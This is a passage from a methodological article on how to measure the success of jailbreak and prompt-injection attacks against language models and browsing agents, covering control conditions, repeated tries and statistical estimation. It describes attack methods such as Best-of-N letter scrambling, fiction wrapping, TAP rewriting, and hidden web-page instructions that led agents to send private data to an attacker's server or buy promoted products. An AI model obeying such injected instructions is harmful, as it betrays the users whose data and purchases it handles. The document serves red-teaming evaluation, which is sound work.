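| 50 requests of type 2 | 50% | 10% |
| All 100 requests | 30% | 30% |

The risk difference is zero, so someone who attacks every request gains nothing on average. But an attacker who can tell the two types apart can attack only type 1 and succeed 50% of the time on both. The average also depends on the mix. With 80 requests of type 1 and 20 of type 2, attacking every request raises the overall failure rate from 18% to 42%. Testers can detect such a pattern by sampling each request many times, whereas doctors usually can't detect it in individual patients. Testers should report the effects on single requests when the attack raises the failure rate on some and lowers it on others.

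### When one failure is enough

Many red teamers, the people who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, would object that they want an existence proof, not a rate. A single example of the system doing something it should never do is enough for them. Chouldechova and colleagues agree that such work is valuable and say their argument is mainly about attack success rates (ASRs) that people might compare.

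The objection is right about some claims. One verified failure is enough to refute the claim that a model never gives out instructions for making a nerve agent. If the rule against giving them out allows no exceptions, the developer has to act whether or not the attack caused the failure. "Verified" means that a competent person has confirmed that the reply breaks the rule and that the logs record which model, settings and input produced the reply. A failure can be verified without being reproduced. If a prompt produces a failure 1% of the time, there is about an 82% chance that 20 further tries will all end in refusals.

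A successful example demonstrates a vulnerability, as Nguyen and colleagues put it, but it doesn't show whether the model would have failed without the attack. This matters when the developer decides what to fix. If the model also fails on 1% of unmodified requests, a filter that blocks the attack's wording won't prevent those failures.

A single failure can be good evidence that an attack caused it if the baseline failure rate is already known to be very low. If a request produced no failures in 10,000 unmodified runs and the model then fails on the first attacked run, chance is a poor explanation for the failure.

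## Choosing the comparison condition

An attack's measured effect is the gap between two failure rates, so it depends as much on the runs without the attack, which testers call the control condition, as on the runs with it. There are four main kinds of control:

| Control condition | What the tester runs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Identical rerun | Exactly the same text and settings again | How much results vary when nothing changes |
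| Unmodified request | The harmful request with no attack | How often the model fails anyway |
| Placebo change | The harmful request with a harmless edit about as large as the attack's | How often the model fails when the text changes in some unimportant way |
| Benign task in the same environment | An agent's ordinary job, with no attack planted in what it reads | How often the agent goes wrong by itself |

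A test can use more than one of these, just as a drug trial can give one group a placebo and another group nothing.

### Identical reruns

An identical rerun shows how often results change by chance. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), a study of gender bias in medical AI, included one even though it ran its models at temperature zero. Five models rated the urgency of 9,346 emergency patients from 1 to 5, based on a description of each patient. When the models rated the same patients again with the gender and first name changed, the rating differed for 9.9% to 43.8% of patients, depending on the model. Young and Matthews also sent 500 unchanged descriptions to Gemini 3 Flash twice, and estimated that chance alone changes 0.4% of its ratings.

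They didn't repeat this check on the other four models, but another part of the study comes close to it. They removed the name, age and gender from both versions of each description and replaced "he" and "she" with "they". That should leave two identical texts, so any difference between the answers should be due to chance.

| Model (temperature zero) | Answers that changed after the gender swap | Answers that changed with name, age and gender removed |
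|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

For Gemini, the gender swap seems to have caused nearly all of the changes. But DeepSeek and Mistral changed their answers about as often when the two texts should have been the same as when the gender was swapped, and Nemotron changed its answers more often when they should have been the same. The comparison is rough because removing the age made the task harder and some texts may have retained a clue to gender. In a separate DeepSeek run that kept the age, the female versions were still rated less urgent somewhat more often. Even so, the noise measured on one model is a poor guide to the noise in another. Young and Matthews had decided in advance to attribute changes in up to 5% of answers to chance,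 a threshold that looks far too low for three of the five models.

Counting changed answers can also hide a real effect. When DeepSeek gave the two versions of a patient different urgency levels, the female version got the lower one 2.15 times as often as the male version. With name, age and gender removed, the ratio was 1.00. Gender therefore influenced DeepSeek's answers, although it hardly affected how many of them changed.

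People who test attacks should likewise compare failure rates instead of counting changed verdicts. If an edit turns ten refusals into failures and ten failures into refusals, twenty verdicts have changed but the failure rate is the same.

### The unmodified request

The MLCommons consortium compared attacks with unmodified requests in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, released in October 2026. Its testers chose 264 prompts, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and eight models that anyone can download. They sent each model every prompt, both as written and in versions produced by known jailbreak methods, and used the same settings and judge for both. The testers built 12 attacks but reported results for only 11 because the automated judge had trouble with the other one.

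MLCommons calls its measure of an attack's effect the Resilience Gap:

RG = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack)

NVR, the non-violating response rate, is the share of replies that don't break MLCommons's safety rules. Since all other replies count as unsafe, the Resilience Gap is the risk difference, the unsafe rate under attack minus the unsafe rate without it. Across all models and attacks, the unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Each prompt had more attacked runs than unmodified ones, but that didn't inflate the unsafe rate under attack, because MLCommons measures the share of replies that are unsafe, not the share of prompts with at least one unsafe reply.

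The gap depends heavily on the kind of harm. The counts in this table follow from the published rates, since 24 prompts and eight models give 192 unmodified replies for each kind:

| Kind of harm | Unsafe replies of 192, no attack | Unsafe rate, no attack | Unsafe rate under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 3 | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 7 | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
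| Non-violent crimes | 17 | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Sex-related crimes | 14 | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 10 | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Intellectual property | 27 | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Defamation | 22 | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 |
| Hate | 34 | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 34 | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 27 | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
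| Sexual content | 39 | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The rates under attack all lie within eight points of each other, while the rates without an attack range from 1.56% to 20.31%, so most of the variation in the gap comes from the control. Someone who saw only the attack success rates would think the attacks had about the same effect on violent crimes as on sexual content. MLCommons attributes the larger gaps to attacks having more refusals to overcome on subjects that models usually refuse.

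The control is also the least precise part of the measurement. For sexual content, 39 of 192 replies to unmodified prompts were unsafe, a rate with a 95% interval of about 15% to 27%. The rate under attack, 17.67%, is lower but well inside that range. If five or six fewer control replies had been unsafe, the negative gap would have disappeared, so the result is not evidence that attacks make models safer on this subject. The small positive gaps for suicide and self-harm, privacy and hate could also be due to chance, but the gaps for violent crimes and weapons are much too large for that. The 192 replies also come from only 24 prompts, which probably increases the uncertainty about sexual content in general. MLCommons describes the control as the smallest sample in its process and the easiest to enlarge.

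Three of the eight models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps over all kinds of harm combined. The overall gap was 7.57 points, but the three smaller models averaged about 21 points, so the five large ones must have averaged close to zero. The overall gap describes neither group well. MLCommons warns that the gap for Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the smaller models, may be too high because it used that model to write the prompts for one attack and to help choose settings for others.

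MLCommons offers several explanations for the negative gaps. A model may not understand a disguised request and so give a harmless answer. The judge may not understand a disguised reply. Or the model may refuse because it recognizes the format of an attack, whatever the request is about. The published results can't separate these explanations.

Applying the attack to harmless requests would help, because a model that refuses those too is reacting to the format. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar check on an older model, a version of Zephyr that its developers had trained to resist attacks that append a string to the request. They appended random characters to 80 harmless questions, and the model refused more of them as the string grew longer, up to about 25 characters. A model like this can have a low or negative gap without being better at recognizing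 harm.

The way MLCommons chose its prompts also limits what its baseline means. It ran about 12,000 public prompts through 12 models and used an automated judge, which often flags safe replies as unsafe, to assess the replies. It dropped every prompt with fewer than two replies judged unsafe. For each kind of harm, it then kept the 75 remaining prompts with the most safe replies. Two reviewers picked 24 of those, preferring prompts that were short, clear and easy to rewrite.

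This screening helps by removing many harmless prompts and leaving refusals for the attacks to overcome. But it means that 11.08% is not the rate at which these models fail on harmful requests in general. It also removes the requests that nearly every model refuses, where a failure under attack would have been the clearest evidence that the attack worked.

### Placebo changes

Comparing an attack with the unmodified request measures the effect of everything the attack changed, including incidental changes in wording. Yang and colleagues call an edit that combines intended and incidental changes a compound treatment. For example, there are many ways to write that a patient is a woman, and a model may respond differently to each.

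One remedy is to test whether the effect holds across many wordings. Yang and colleagues instead compared the edit with a placebo, usually a paraphrase that shouldn't affect the answer. The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit does. When they paraphrased 5% of the tokens in descriptions of patients, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer to one question about care in 6% of cases, compared with 14% when they paraphrased 60% of the tokens. They therefore had another model write paraphrases to a target size, with up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point. This worked for 98% of the gender edits, but most of the paraphrases that had to match heavier rewrites fell short.

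On 919 medical exam questions, an 8-billion-parameter model changed 14.9% of its answers after the gender swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase, a gap that could easily be chance. A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% and 6.0%, and chance is less likely to explain that gap. The larger model probably does react to gender, but the excess over the paraphrase is 1.4 points, much less than the raw 7.4%.

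Yang and colleagues then reanalyzed a study that had found language models more sensitive than human experts to a patient's gender and writing style. It used 100 patient descriptions and four kinds of edit: swapping the gender, removing it, adding expressions of doubt, and adding expressive language such as exclamations. Across three questions, two models and five statistical measures, these edits gave 120 comparisons with a paraphrase. Only five were statistically significant, all for expressive language on the smaller model.

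A method that can't detect effects would also produce few significant results, so the researchers checked that theirs could detect one. They swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. The answer changed in 87% of cases on one model and 96% on the other, compared with at most 3% after a paraphrase.

The method also found a real bias on another data set, made up of short biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the odds that two Qwen models gave to "professor" by about 40%. The models were usually so confident that this rarely changed their final answer. On the larger model, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did.

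A nonsignificant result in such a test doesn't prove that the edit has no effect. A hundred descriptions is a small sample, and a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, which makes the edit's effect harder to detect. But the choice between a placebo and an identical rerun clearly matters. Yang and colleagues also compared the four edits with reruns of the unchanged text, ten replies at a time. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 differed from the reruns by more than chance would explain. Only two of those 14 also differed significantly from the paraphrases. Some of that drop may be due to the different statistical tests used in the two comparisons. Still, it suggests that many edits affect a model's answers, but no more than ordinary rewording would.

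All of this work is about bias, and only part of it applies to attacks. Incidental changes in wording are a nuisance in a bias test because the claim is about gender, but an attacker benefits from the whole edit. If a strange string of characters makes a model give out dangerous instructions, the developer has a problem even if any strange string would have done the same. The unmodified request is therefore the right control for testing whether an attack works.

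A placebo is the right control for finding out why an attack works. Someone who claims that persuasion overcomes refusals should also test rewrites of the same length that contain no persuasion. For an attack that appends a computer-optimized string, the natural placebo is a random string of the same length in the same position. The placebo must leave the request as harmful as it was, because a model might answer a softened request more often for that reason alone.

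Suppose a model fails on 5% of replies to unmodified requests, 9% after a placebo edit the same size as the attack, and 30% under attack. The attack raises the failure rate by 25 points. Any edit of that size would add about 4 of those points, and the other 21 depend on the attack's content. The 25-point figure measures what an attacker gains and the 21-point figure measures how much the attack's design matters, so a tester who reported only one would mislead readers about the other.

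Evaluators have to measure the placebo effect on harmful requests, because a paraphrase that changes 14% of answers to exam questions might hardly ever turn a refusal into a failure.

### Whether a random edit is a placebo or a weak attack

Random typing errors are a flawed placebo because they can get past a model's refusal, even though nobody designed them to. Vega and colleagues tested them as an attack on 17 models from 2024 and earlier. They made 25 random versions of each of 450 harmful requests, either by changing, inserting or deleting about 5% of the characters, or by adding a random string. Under greedy decoding, scattered character changes raised the success rate by at least 10 points on nearly all of the models. Added strings had a smaller effect, less than half as large in some cases.

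But that comparison gave the edited requests 25 chances and the unmodified request only one, since greedy decoding normally returns the same reply each time. Vega and colleagues therefore repeated the test with sampling at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, so that the unmodified request also got 25 different replies. Random edits then tended to lower the success rate, although deleting characters still raised it on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3.

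This suggests that the edits mainly served as another way to sample new replies from the model. On most models they did about as well as no edit or slightly worse, but on a few, deleting characters acted as a weak attack. A tester therefore can't assume that a random edit is harmless and should measure it against the unmodified request, using the same settings and number of tries.

The MLCommons results show a similar pattern on newer models. Attacks that perturb the request's text, encode it or try to override the model's instructions directly had average unsafe rates of 12.0% to 14.9%, not much above the 11.08% without an attack. Role-play and template attacks reached 35.7%. With the weaker attacks as the control, role-play and template attacks would still add more than 20 percentage points. This is only a rough placebo comparison, because MLCommons did not match the weaker attacks to the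 role-play prompts in length.

A tester who uses random edits as a placebo also has to average the results over all of them, because trying 25 random edits and keeping the one that produced a failure is itself an attack.

### Controls for agents

An agent can fail without writing anything forbidden, for example by buying the wrong product, getting lost on a website or stopping before the job is done. Many attacks on agents use prompt injection, which hides instructions in web pages or other material that the agent reads. In tests of these attacks, the user's request is harmless, so the usual control is the same task without the hidden instructions, rather than an unmodified harmful request.

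Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, ran such controls for StakeBench, a test of agents that shop online. They combined two agent programs, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, with two models each. Instructions hidden in a simulated shop achieved the attacker's goal in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the combination. For the control, the researchers took 60 cases, removed the hidden instructions and ran each case three times, for 180 runs per combination. They then compared these runs with attacked runs of the same cases:

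| Agent and model | Increase in disrupted tasks under attack (points) | Increase in erratic behavior under attack (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BrowserUse with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.2 | 15.0 |
| BrowserUse with GPT-5 | 20.6 | 2.2 |
| NanoBrowser with GPT-5 | 17.2 | 1.1 |
| NanoBrowser with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.1 | 5.0 |

Erratic behavior includes going around in circles or insisting that an existing product doesn't exist. The increases in disrupted tasks are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance, but the smallest increase in erratic behavior, 1.1 percentage points, is only two runs in 180.

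Wang and colleagues published these differences but not the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how often the agents failed without an attack. They also don't report how often the control runs ended in the result the attacker wanted. This matters for some of the attacks, such as those meant to make the agent buy a certain product, because the agent might have bought it anyway.

In a smaller experiment in the same work, an agent chose among three packs of Diet Pepsi, 30 times in each condition. It chose the 15-pack 3 times in the control condition, where the picture was unaltered, and 23 times after the researchers added false promotional badges. Because the agent sometimes chose the 15-pack without the attack, the attack probably wasn't responsible for all 23 choices.

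When the researchers also gave that pack a low rating, the agent chose it 7 times out of 30. They conclude that the altered picture had an effect despite the rating. But they report no runs with the rating and the original picture, so this result has no proper control. The difference between 7 and 3 choices out of 30 could also easily be due to chance.

Ordinary incompetence can also make an attack look weaker than it is. In one StakeBench experiment, an attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent started from the shop's home page, and in 97.2% when it started at the hidden instructions. Wang and colleagues think the agent often went wrong before reaching the instructions. The success rate for the full task depends on both how well the agent navigates and how easily the instructions mislead it, so a more capable agent could have a higher attack success rate without being easier to mislead.

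Because agents fail at ordinary tasks for many reasons, task failure is a noisy sign of an attack. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) used an outcome that almost never happens without an attack. Its agent, which ran on the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, summarized web pages, some of which contained hidden instructions to send private data to the attacker's server. The agent contacted that server in 423 of 480 runs with such pages (88%) and in none of 120 control runs with harmless pages. The server recorded each contact, so the researchers didn't need a judge to interpret the agent's behavior.

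An attack's effect is easier to detect when the measured outcome is rare without the attack. Suppose a tester runs an agent 180 times with an attack and 180 times without it, and the attack adds 5 percentage points to the rate of some outcome. If the outcome is general task failure and the agent normally fails 20% of the time, the tester might see 45 failures with the attack and 36 without. An attack with no effect would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. If the outcome never happens without the attack, the tester might see 9 cases with the attack and none without. An attack with no effect would produce that result less than once in 500 tests.

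Zero contacts in 120 control runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. But if the harmless pages didn't mention the attacker's server, the true rate is probably far lower, because the agent would have had to invent the address to contact it.

That makes the baseline very low, but the control can't rule out that an agent sometimes opens a link just because it appears on a page. A tester could check this by adding a placebo page that contains the address as an ordinary link, without any instructions. A stricter outcome would also help, such as counting only messages that contain a made-up password placed in the agent's context.

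Lan and colleagues deliberately made the attack easy. The private data was in plain view of the model, and the system prompt contained little beyond the format for using tools. The 88% is therefore a poor guide to how often agents in real use would leak data. Making the attack easy doesn't invalidate the comparison with the control runs, as long as those runs used the same setup.

Measuring only a very specific outcome can miss other damage. In one StakeBench attack on BrowserUse with GPT-5, hidden instructions told the agent to post a bad review. It did so in only 2 of 36 runs, but the user's own task went wrong in 29. To know how many of those 29 failures the attack caused, a tester would need the failure rate for the same task without the hidden instructions.

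## Success within several tries

A request that a model nearly always refuses will probably get through eventually if someone sends it often enough. Suppose every try has the same probability p of producing a failure, and tries don't affect each other. One try avoids a failure with probability 1 − p, two tries both avoid one with probability (1 − p)², and K tries all avoid one with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. Otherwise at least one try produces a failure, so the probability of success within K tries is

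1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Take an attack that doubles a request's failure probability from 1% to 2%:

| Tries (K) | At least one failure, no attack | At least one failure, under attack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% | 8.7 |
| 69 | 50.0% | 75.2% | 25.2 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 86.7% | 23.3 |
| 392 | 98.1% | 99.96% | 1.9 |

The attack doubles the chance of failure on each try in every row, but as the number of tries grows, the gap in the chance of at least one failure rises to about 25 points and then almost vanishes. A tester who sent 100 such requests 392 times each would expect about 98 of them to fail at least once without the attack and all 100 with it. The tester might conclude that the attack does nothing. But if the tester counted failed replies instead, there would be about 392 in 39,200 without the attack and 784 with it, a difference far too large to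 be chance.

Many tries can therefore hide a real effect. They can also make a false one appear if the attack and the baseline get different numbers of tries. A useless attack that gets 100 tries at each of these requests will succeed on 63% of them, while the baseline success rate with one try each will be 1%.

### A comparison of 392 tries with one

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues proposed Generation Exploitation, an attack that changes the sampling settings but not the request. They used 49 combinations of settings and sampled eight replies under each, for 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the reply that looked most harmful, and the request counted as a success if the judge flagged that reply. On Llama 2 13B, the attack success rate was 0.89. The rival attack, GCG, had a rate of 0.31 but got only one reply per request.

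Chouldechova and colleagues point out that any request that causes a failure at least 1% of the time in one try has at least a 98% chance of causing one within 392 tries. The two rates therefore estimate different things, and comparing them is not conceptually coherent. GCG produced 500 versions of its added string for each request, so Huang's team could also have given it 392 tries by sampling a reply to each of 392 versions.

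Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether the sampling settings themselves made the model easier to break. In their replication on Llama 2, the success rate on one try hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success rate within 49 tries rose with temperature and when top-k or top-p sampling included more of the unlikely tokens.

A higher temperature can raise the share of requests that fail at least once in 49 tries (the 49-try rate) without changing the one-try rate, because it spreads the failures over more requests. Suppose that at a low temperature 20 of 100 requests always fail and the other 80 never do, so both rates are 20%. If at a high temperature the first 20 fail 60% of the time and the other 80 fail 10% of the time, the one-try rate is still 20%, but the 49-try rate is more than 99%.

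High temperatures therefore help an attacker who can retry. But the replication partly contradicts the claim by Huang's team that some settings make models more vulnerable to a single attempt.

### Resending the unmodified request

The obvious control for an attack that gets K tries is to send the unmodified request K times. Chu's team gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries on each of 160 prompts, many of which turned out to be harmless, but measured the baseline with a single reply per prompt. On Llama 2 7B, that baseline was 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same prompts 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, the share of prompts with at least one failure was 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had reached 0.88 (± 0.04) on this model, and most of the others were below 0.6.

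The comparison between 0.83 and 0.88 is inexact because the two teams used different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most replies, but a gap of 0.05 is only eight prompts out of 160, so a small difference in strictness could create or remove it. Ordinary use of Llama 2 would not necessarily produce a failure on 83% of harmful requests, because the harmless prompts raise both figures and a temperature of 2.0 is far above what most users get. That temperature makes the test an attack on the settings rather than a pure baseline. Still, the result shows that many tries at a high temperature can do about as well as most published jailbreaks without changing the request, and Chouldechova and colleagues want new attacks to beat that before anyone calls them effective.

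The October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues avoids the problem with temperature. They sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. With a single reply per request, none of their three judges had counted any failures. With 100 replies, the share of requests with at least one failure depended on the judge:

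| Judge | Requests with at least one failure in 100 replies |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 with detailed scoring instructions | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | about 42% |

The search for refusal phrases also counts incoherent text, and with 100 replies per request even rare judge errors can add many false failures.

Even the 50% is higher than the Qwen3 judge's score for any of the eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tried on this model. The best attack, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, reached 30%. But each attack had at most five replies per request in the final scoring, while the unmodified requests had 100. With 100 tries each, the attacks would probably have scored higher too, so this comparison doesn't show whether they work.

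Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared attacked and unaltered requests over equal numbers of tries in *Depth, Not Breadth*. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, 100 times each, at a temperature of 1.0. The model complied at least once with 52 of the unaltered requests. They then used Best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack that repeatedly scrambles a request's letters and capitals at random until the model complies. With 100 tries per request, the attack succeeded on 89. The attack's effect at K = 100 is therefore 37 percentage points, which is much too large to be chance but less than half of the 89% that a report on the attack alone would give.

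Vega and colleagues found that random edits did no better than resending on most older models. Their edits changed only about 5% of the characters, which may explain the difference. Either way, a tester can't assume that resending accounts for all or none of an attack's success.

Resending works as a control only if the tries really differ. In an early version of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues sent one fixed attack text 100 times at temperature zero with a fixed seed. The replies differed only because of small variations on the server, so the 100 tries were close to one try copied 100 times. They raised the temperature and reran everything. To catch this mistake, they recommend dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of tries. In their corrected results, the typical value was between 0.97 and 1. A low value doesn't always mean there was an error, because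 a filter that blocks a request may return the same standard refusal every time.

### Giving every attack the same budget

The number of tries can also decide which of two attacks looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues used the Vicuna model to compare the science-fiction attack with one that keeps rewriting the request. When the science-fiction attack got one reply per request and the rewriting attack got five separate searches of up to five rounds each, the rewriting attack had a success rate of 64% and the science-fiction attack 32%. When they gave the science-fiction attack five replies and the rewriting attack only one search of up to five rounds, the rewriting attack's rate fell to 16% and the science-fiction attack's rose to 66%.

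With 50 requests, both gaps are larger than chance would normally produce. But the second test gave the rewriting attack fewer starting points as well as fewer replies. Each round builds on the one before, so a search that starts badly may never recover. The reversal shows that the ranking depends on the procedure, but it doesn't show how much of the change is due to the number of tries.

In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) propose a more systematic comparison. They give each attack the same maximum number of replies from the model under test, which they call target calls, and count a request as broken once any reply is a failure. They report the success rate at every budget up to the maximum, rather than one final figure. They tested 11 attacks on five models, with 200 harmful requests and up to 100 calls per request.

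TAP is an attack in which a second model drafts and refines rewrites of a request. On Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, 96.0% to 91.5%. The first gap is 34 requests and hard to attribute to chance, but the second is only nine. On GPT-4o, TAP was still well ahead after 100 calls, 85.0% to 54.5%. Which attack succeeds more often can therefore depend on the model as well as the number of calls.

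He and colleagues count calls because a tester can observe them for any attack on any model, whereas only the company that runs a closed model knows how much computation each reply takes. A real attacker may also run short of calls, since companies limit how many requests an account can send and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful ones.

But attacks that make the same number of calls can take different amounts of effort. The attack with the highest average success rate, 98.7%, needed fewer than four calls per request on average because it had another model rewrite the prompt, sometimes repeatedly, before sending it. Attacks built on fixed templates didn't use all the calls they were allowed. They ran each template once at temperature zero and stopped after five or eight calls, although an attacker could have raised the temperature and continued. One of them, CodeAttack, still averaged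 90.7% with at most eight calls, compared with 81.3% for Best-of-N with up to 100.

The main results from He and colleagues allow a fair comparison between attacks, but they include no unmodified requests, so they don't show how much any attack adds to resending the request. On Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues measured a 52% success rate without an attack, which suggests that resending alone might account for about half of Best-of-N's 96%. This estimate is rough because the two teams used different judges and different samples of requests.

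A tester who has saved more replies on one side than on the other can still compare them at the same K. If a request has M saved replies and k of them are failures, the probability that K replies chosen at random include at least one failure is

1 − C(M − k, K) / C(M, K)

where C(M, K) is the number of ways to choose K replies out of M. With 100 unmodified replies and 2 failures, for example, the probability for K = 10 is 19.1%. Averaging this over all requests gives a ten-try baseline for an attack that got ten tries, without discarding any data.

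### When requests differ in difficulty

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ applies to one request at a time. If a tester uses a value of p averaged over many requests, the result is usually too high.

The system card that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 includes a prompt-injection test that the security company Gray Swan built with several AI developers and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. The test has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which came from a competition and had worked against several models. A single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. Anthropic reported a 20.0% success rate within 15 attempts, compared with the roughly 38% expected if every attempt had a 3.1% chance.

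Suppose that 22% of cases have a 14% chance of success on each try and the rest have none. The one-try rate is then 3.1% and the success rate within 15 tries is about 20%, as reported. An easy case counts only once even if several tries succeed, and more tries on a case with no chance of success add nothing. The curve 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ gets flatter as p rises, so for a given average chance per try, the success rate within K tries is always lower when the chance varies between cases.

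Other published figures show the same pattern. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five tasks in which hidden instructions tried to hijack an agent. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% when each attack got 25. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for one, ten and 100 attempts in an earlier Gray Swan test. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The table compares all of these with what a constant rate would imply:

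| Model and test | Tries | One-try rate | Implied by a constant rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 28 scenarios | 15 | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 28 scenarios | 15 | 0.5% | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, 28 scenarios | 15 | 0.2% | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 10 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 100 | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
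| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | 17.8% | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 25 | 57% | nearly 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 66% | 7.1% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

The rows with very low one-try rates are rough because of rounding. Unequal difficulty may also be only part of the explanation, since some of these attackers choose their next attempt based on earlier ones. But the last row leaves little doubt that difficulty matters. About 15 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same scenario. The one-try rate in that scenario was about 7.5%, while none of the 200 attempts on each of the other 13 succeeded, so the overall rate of 0.54% doesn't describe any single scenario.

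Whether a safeguard appears to help can depend on whether attack successes are counted by attempt or by scenario. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on coding tasks with and without probes, which check what an agent reads for hidden instructions. With the probes on, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Both changes could easily be due to chance, and the first amounts to about three successes in 8,000 attempts.

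A name such as "Best-of-N" doesn't show whether a tester measured success per try or within several tries. In a post about its browser extension, Anthropic described a "Best-of-N" attacker that got 100 attempts in each environment, but it calculated the success rate as a share of attacks. That is a one-try rate, though a reader might mistake it for the rate of success within 100 tries.

### Predicting many tries from a few

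Running thousands of tries per request takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result from fewer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each request has its own constant failure probability, and that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The number of failures in a fixed number of tries then follows a Beta-binomial distribution.

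The average one-try rate in this model is α / (α + β). Requests that survive a try are harder than average, so the chance of failure on the next try is lower. Among requests that have survived j tries, it is

α / (α + β + j)

With α = 0.15 and β = 4.7, an attack has a 3.1% chance of succeeding on the first try but only a 0.8% chance on the fifteenth if the first fourteen fail. Multiplying the chances of failure over 15 tries leaves about 80% of requests unbroken, so these illustrative values also match the two published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

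To apply the model, Feng and colleagues try each request n times and find the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. When K is large, the unbroken share shrinks roughly in proportion to K raised to the power −α. So if Sₙ is the measured success within n tries, the prediction for K tries is

1 − (1 − Sₙ) × (n / K)^α

For example, if an attack breaks 70% of requests within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the model predicts about 88% within 1,000.

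Feng and colleagues checked such predictions on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. Using 100 tries per request, their Beta model predicted attack success within 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed failure rate into the constant-rate formula, had an average error of 12.04 points. It assumes that a request with no failures in 100 tries will never fail, but many of those requests fail later. For Best-of-N against GPT-4.1-mini with one of the judges, the simpler method predicted 77% and the Beta model 89%, while the measured rate was 93%.

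The prediction depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, which a few tries can't confirm. The split into 22% easy cases and 78% hopeless ones fits the GPT-5.6 Sol figures about as well as the Beta distribution above, but it predicts that success will level off at 22%, while the Beta distribution predicts 38% within 100 tries.

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that a Beta distribution underestimated how often repeated attacks succeed. They attacked three models protected by a defense that tells the model to assess each request before answering, and within 100 tries the attack broke 67%, 22% and 15% of requests. The fitted distribution, which included an extra allowance for requests the attack can never break, gave only 55.3%, 18.9% and 9.3% for the same 100 tries. Its predictions for 1,000 tries were also lower than the shares already broken in 100, which is impossible because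 the share can't fall as tries are added. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor fit to the mix of requests, since some broke on almost every try and many others only rarely, and they drew no conclusions about larger numbers of tries.

This suggests an easy check of whether the fitted model reproduces the data it was fitted to. It doesn't directly refute Feng and colleagues, because Zhang's team fitted the distribution by a different method and didn't tie the prediction to the rate measured at 100 tries.

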